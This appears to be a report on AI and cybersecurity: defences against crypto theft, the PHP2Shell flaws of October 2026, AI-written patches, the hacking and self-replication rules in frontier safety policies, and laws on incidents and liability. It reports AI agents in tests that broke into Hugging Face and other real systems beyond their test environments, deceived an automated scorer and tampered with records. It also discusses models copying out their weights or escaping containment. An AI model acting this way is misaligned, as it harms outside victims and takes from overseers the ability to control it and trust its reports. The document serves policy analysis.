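| Several required signatures | Yes | Yes | Only their controls | Bybit, 2025 |
| Withdrawal delays | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Beanstalk, 2022 |
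| Contract audits | No | No | Yes | Balancer, 2025 |
| Emergency pauses | No | Yes | Yes | Balancer, 2025 |
| Tracing and freezing | After a theft | After a theft | After a theft | Binance, 2026 |

Offline keys stay on a device without an internet connection, so a remote intruder cannot copy them directly. The device's software can still be faulty, as it was in the Coldcard theft. An exchange can protect only part of its money this way, because it also needs online wallets like the ones hackers emptied at Binance.

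A wallet can also require several people to approve each payment. Suppose it needs three of five signatures and a thief has a 10% chance of compromising any one signer. If those chances are independent, the thief has less than a 1% chance of compromising three. The chances are not independent if all the signers rely on the same software. In the Bybit theft of February 2025, hackers altered the web page where the signers reviewed payments. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer, but their signatures released the money from a wallet whose keys were kept offline. Checking the payment on a separate device, with different software, would have protected them better than adding more signers.

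Delays give people time to react. The contract's rules prevented the thief who attacked The DAO in 2016 from withdrawing the money for about four weeks, and during that time the Ethereum network agreed on the rule change that returned it. But a delay doesn't help if nobody acts during it. In 2022 an attacker publicly proposed a harmful rule change to Beanstalk, a project that issued a coin meant to stay at one dollar, and had to wait a day before he could carry it out. Nobody recognised the danger, and the project lost about $180 million. A cap on how much a wallet may pay out per hour would have limited the loss at Binance, though customers would sometimes have had to wait for their money.

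Audits and pauses protect smart contracts. An audit looks for mistakes before thieves can exploit them, and developers can now run the same kind of search on their own code that AI agents performed in SCONE-bench. Still, several firms had audited Balancer before the theft of November 2025. Its developers paused some of the affected pools of money, but many were too old to pause because contracts of this kind allowed it only for a limited time. The time limit exists because whoever can pause a contract can also lock honest users out of their money, and attackers have a reason to steal that power.

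Tracing cannot prevent a theft, but it can reduce what the thief keeps, as it did after the Binance theft.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. In OpenAI's view, advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

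*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the flaws had come up in 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in several years. The maintainers disagreed about how to repair it. Each option risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to overload or forcing changes on many add-ons that other people maintain. Nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to run code, so the repair stalled and restarted for months.

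On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, writes that AI had helped Calif develop working exploits for bugs that earlier researchers had considered impossible to exploit. So at least one of the flaws was already known, and the new information was how dangerous it was. This led the security team to make the repair its top priority, and the repair took about ten weeks.

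The maintainers gave the patch to large web hosts in advance so that many servers would be safe before attackers could study it. Rumours began to spread two days before the release. According to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and the software supplier Chainguard released the fix early. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. Even so, Whittaker thinks the secrecy largely held.

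An attacker tried to exploit the flaws even earlier, on 17 October, according to Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*. This was the first attempt recorded by the decoy servers Amazon runs to observe attackers. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by that night.

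A filter in front of a website can block requests that look like the attack before the program behind it is patched. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's filter was active 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. By 25 October, CrowdSec had seen 1,187 addresses send such requests, and the number of new addresses had levelled off at about 130 a day. CrowdSec sells this protection, but Defiant, which guards more than 5 million WordPress sites, had also found no successful attack by 22 October.

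Other owners took their sites offline. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Japanese banks did so, and that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attacks.

### What happened after the first week

As of 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation, though a researcher's decoy servers had recorded successful attacks. On 29 October, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that had compromised 24 firewalls. They were made by Palo Alto Networks, according to Jones (2026) in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*.

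The attackers identified about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them down to 240 targets and concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream found that the attackers had used Chinese AI models and installed Claude Code. It thinks they probably still have access to the organisation's network. The US cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment, so this account rests mainly on Dream's investigation.

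Most of these attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch came out. This timing supports Amazon's argument that companies should measure patching times in hours, because attackers now act before deadlines of seven or 30 days have passed. But the owner of a firewall usually can't replace the PHP inside it and has to wait for the manufacturer to update it.

Greig cites an estimate by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, that about half of the vulnerable systems will never receive a patch. VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them used versions that no longer get fixes, while 85,000 used the latest releases available before the emergency. The security commentator Sanabria says PHP is also built into old routers, storage devices and office equipment, though he considers these a low risk unless strangers can reach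 them over a network.

These figures help explain why there was no wave of break-ins. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The rapid response may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been too hard to exploit to cause one. Whittaker's verdict is "We got lucky." If about half of the vulnerable systems had no patch coming and attackers still did not take them over in large numbers, patching cannot be the whole explanation. Sanabria found in the second week that none of the public exploits seemed to work. The difficulty of exploiting the flaws probably mattered a great deal, but website owners could not have known on 21 October how long it would hold attackers back.

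A month later, another flaw reopened the same route into PHP servers and could let attackers run code on them, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026). Fixing one flaw does not necessarily fix the part of the design that made it dangerous.

### Why repair takes longer than discovery

AI can already write patches for many software flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. DARPA planted flaws in copies of real open-source software, and seven teams' systems tried to find and repair them without human help. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

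Google DeepMind's repair agent, CodeMender, moved from competition tasks to software that people use. In October 2025, Google reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the maintainers. This review keeps out bad patches but also limits how quickly good ones arrive.

In the PHP case, the hard part was choosing a repair. An AI system might have drafted every option the maintainers were considering in 2024 and tested each one against thousands of add-ons, but someone would still have had to decide which programs to break. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*) and asked companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security. It has since changed its procedures so that such disputes reach its leadership sooner.

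The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. The number of proposed code changes nearly doubled in a year (Radar Digital, *PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee*). In May, the foundation announced a security team funded by a grant from Alpha-Omega, which finances open-source security (The PHP Foundation, 2026). The grant came before the emergency, but two years after the audit that found the flaw. AI makes the staff shortage worse when it produces reports faster than people can judge them, as maintainers told Anthropic during Project Glasswing.

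### Who gains from AI, attackers or defenders?

Attackers may gain in the short run, mainly because they can act sooner than defenders. They can use a flaw the day they learn of it, while defenders have to agree on a repair, test it and get millions of people to install it. AI shortens attackers' work more than defenders' work. A published patch can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. With smart contracts, thieves also have the advantage, according to Gervais and Zhou's calculation.

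People who think defenders are already gaining can cite the same events in PHP. Researchers reported the flaws more than two months before the first known attack. Calif and Trail of Bits had working exploits and kept them private, apart from the video. A single fix to widely used software also helps everyone who updates. And defenders can search code for flaws before releasing it, when attackers often can't see it.

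At least three groups found the same PHP flaws within a short time. If capable models tend to find the same mistakes, an attacker will probably soon find any flaw a defender leaves unrepaired, but each repair is also more likely to remove a flaw an attacker would have used. If attackers and defenders mostly found different flaws, repairs would reduce the danger much less.

Over the long run, the number of flaws left in a program depends on how quickly developers add them and how quickly they repair them. If they add the same number each month and repair a fixed share of those that exist, the total settles at:

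remaining flaws = flaws added per month ÷ share repaired per month

A software project that adds ten flaws a month and repairs 5% of its existing flaws each month will eventually level off at 200 flaws. If AI helps it repair 20% each month, the total will level off at 50. If AI also leads its programmers to write twice as much code with the same rate of mistakes, the total will level off at 100, which is still half the original number.

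In this simple model, defenders have the advantage as long as somebody keeps repairing flaws. For an abandoned program, the share repaired is zero, so the flaws remain while attackers' tools for finding them improve. AI may therefore make browsers and large cloud services safer and old routers more dangerous. The owners of those routers would gain more from replacing them or disconnecting them from the internet than from any improvement in AI-written patches.

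## What do safety policies and laws require?

AI companies chose most of their safeguards themselves, and many have published rules for when they will apply stronger ones. In these rules, usually called a frontier safety policy, a company names a dangerous ability (the threshold), explains how it will test for that ability, and sets out what must happen if a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, ten of which named cyberattacks or cyber weapons as a threat. Only Magic, which builds coding models, listed autonomous replication by name.

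### How three companies treat hacking and self-replication

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for hacking | None in this policy | Two levels, High and Critical | One level, based on added harm |
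| Threshold for self-replication | None | None; a topic for research | None; the nearest levels concern misalignment |
| Test | A written argument about risk, based on many kinds of evidence | Capability tests and expert judgement | Tests meant to give early warning |
| What must follow | Regular public reports on risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards and a reviewed safety case before release |

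OpenAI's rules on hacking are the most specific. A model is rated High if it removes a bottleneck that limits large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical is the only level at which the company must have working safeguards against the danger before it has any plan to release the model. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating in September. Such a rule protects people only if the company recognises a model's hacking ability before the model uses it. No OpenAI model was rated Critical in July, when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

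Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model would help attackers enough to cause severe additional harm. Additional harm is closer to what people care about than a test score is, but it is harder to measure because it requires estimating what attackers would have done without the model.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a third for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and a fourth for automated research. The company's rules on hacking are in a separate, less well-known document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet California's legal requirements. The framework sorts models into tiers of cyberattack risk and also covers sabotage and loss of control.

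Companies and California's law also define catastrophe differently. Anthropic's voluntary policy addresses existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as severe harm. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The NotPetya worm, which cost over $10 billion, might therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

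### How self-replication lost its threshold

In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's policy called for stricter safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get further tests, and Anthropic would speed up work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while it was still working out the threats, and had since decided that replication at that level did not justify the stricter standard. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has no threshold for replication.

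OpenAI made a similar change. Its first framework, from 2023, tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself. The Decoder reports that the 2025 version moved autonomous replication to research categories for dangers that OpenAI understood too poorly or could not yet test well. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had a threshold for a model that could obtain resources and run more copies of itself on rented hardware, but the next version dropped that threshold.

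OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either too sudden or too lasting to fix afterwards. In April 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could measure self-replication well, because the available tests covered its steps separately. The Palisade and Toronto experiments have since tested breaking in and copying together, so difficulty of measurement is now a weaker reason not to track self-replication fully.

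A better reason for dropping the threshold on self-copying is that the harm is limited. Copying a small model onto a poorly secured server does little damage by itself. A 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download can already do it, so a company that held back its own product would not keep the ability from anyone else. But a threshold could also require a company to isolate a model and guard its weights more closely once the model could install itself elsewhere, which would be useful even if small open-weight models had the same skill. The companies gave up that safeguard too, although some of their other rules on security and misalignment partly replace it.

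### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Version 3.0 also dropped the promise that many people had understood as a commitment to pause. Earlier versions said Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that a developer that stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful companies and lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

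Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. "Highly capable" means able to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or to accelerate AI progress dramatically. Hacking skill alone would therefore not trigger either promise.

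Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. The new public reports still rely mostly on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

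Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor failed to match them. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could be very expensive. They think it is better to be open about such limits than to leave in place a promise that nobody will follow.

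That defence applies better to the pause than to hacking. The earlier policy listed cyber operations as an ability under active assessment, but version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer expected hacking to cause a catastrophe. That would fit the policy's narrow definition of "catastrophe", but the company has since considered hacking dangerous enough to delay a model.

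### What has changed since the summer incidents

In August, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached the highest thresholds. OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it rated Astra on 1 September. Accounts conflict over who applies the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

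In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to uncertainty after the incidents in its hacking tests. The ratings aren't numerical, so outsiders can't tell how large the change is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on a series of claims, the first of which is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The limitations it lists include that this claim might be wrong and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

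On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks for a new model because, without better safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse it and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also restricted its employees' use of the model, gave outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and will try waiting two weeks before it uses a new model to train others.

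The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy did not require it to delay a model for its hacking skill. Its decision to do so anyway is evidence that a company may act cautiously without a binding rule, at least when its leaders are worried and the delay is short. It is much weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay while competitors released similar models. Amodei wants legislation that would let a federal body decide when training should pause. Anthropic (2026) had already proposed US legislation that would create legal duties covering offensive hacking and loss of control, enforced by an agency with the power to act on test results.

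OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to require model developers, hosting companies, businesses that build on the models, and users to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would apply to people who run open-weight models, whom no developer's policy can bind, but it would be hard to enforce against those who run them in secret.

### The European Union's rules

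The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. The law presumes this risk in models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Companies must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. METR notes that companies that sign the code must divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must assess the risks of both cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the code explicitly includes cases in which a model copies out its own weights.

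European law still requires developers to report self-copying, although the companies' policies no longer use it as a threshold. This duty applies only after a model has copied itself, and it sets no capability level at which a developer must isolate a model.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

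The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers argue the law does not cover these tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI could make this argument for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The argument would not work for any model that was already on the market when it was tested.

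The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The agents attacked real systems, but the companies could reply that they had planned laboratory tests and did not want the agents to leave the laboratory. The Commission can cite its July 2025 guidelines, under which developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and no court has ruled on the question. If the courts accept the companies' reading, the law would be weakest when the companies run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

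### Reporting incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company chooses its own thresholds but can be fined for breaking the rules it sets. It must also publish its reasons for any significant change to the framework. That requirement covers Anthropic's compliance framework but not its voluntary policy, so Anthropic could remove hacking from the voluntary policy without explaining why.

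New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires published frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
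| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but in both states the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's definition covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

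On a plain reading, the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have counted. Nobody was hurt, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents directed most of their deception at an automated scorer. A regulator might see the agents' tampering with records inside OpenAI differently. OpenAI disclosed its part within days anyway, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The next company may have less reason to disclose if the victim hasn't announced it first.

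A deadline is also no help if the developer doesn't notice the incident. In California the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic took months to discover its own. Requiring companies to monitor their tests would address this more directly than shortening the deadline. Outside audits could also help, and Illinois will require them every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

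### The White House accord

At the federal level, the companies have made only voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 they and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The White House announced the first deadlines in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

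The auditors' appointment comes a month before the standards, so at first they may have to decide for themselves what to check. An auditor who only confirmed that a company followed its own procedures would have found little wrong with a hacking test that those procedures allowed. An auditor with access to test records could check whether a test environment was really offline, which neither Anthropic nor its contractor Irregular had done. Since the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline mainly risks its reputation and its relations with the government.

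### Who answers when an agent breaks in?

Prosecutors cannot charge an AI system, so they would need to show that a person or company had the state of mind the crime requires. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised.

In 1991, an appeals court upheld Robert Tappan Morris's conviction for releasing a computer worm, although he argued that he had not meant it to cause damage. He had meant to enter other people's computers, and the law did not also require him to intend the damage. Someone who deliberately released a self-spreading agent today would be in much the same position, even if they lost control of it.

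The testers of 2026 were in a different position, and on the published facts a criminal case looks weak. They told agents to attack targets built for the purpose, and no published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI wanted the agents to attack outsiders. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's staff ignored earlier warnings. American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but the staff appear to have misunderstood the warnings rather than avoided learning what they meant.

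Victims can also sue for compensation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some civil claims but excludes those based on negligently designed software, so a victim would probably rely on the ordinary law of negligence. The victim would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care, was careless, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. The investigations provide plenty of evidence about carelessness. The loss may be harder to establish, because American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial harm without injury or damage to property, and the cost of investigating an intrusion might count as purely financial.

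A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company from defending itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, a court might divide responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular.

Some legal scholars think victims should not have to prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, as they treat blasting with explosives. Developers would then pay for the harm their AI caused even if they had been careful. A company could object that this rule is for activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care, whereas better isolation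 would probably have prevented the break-ins of 2026. That objection may weaken as models get better at escaping from well-built environments.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft for Congress, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In Europe, new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026 and don't require victims to prove carelessness. But only individuals can claim compensation, so a company like Hugging Face could not, and the rules don't apply to a model that its developer never put on the market.

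Liability would be least effective against a self-spreading system. Few developers could pay for damage on the scale of NotPetya, so victims with a good legal claim might still go uncompensated. The police may never identify someone who retrained an open-weight model and released it, and the model's original developer would argue that it could not control what a stranger did with the weights.
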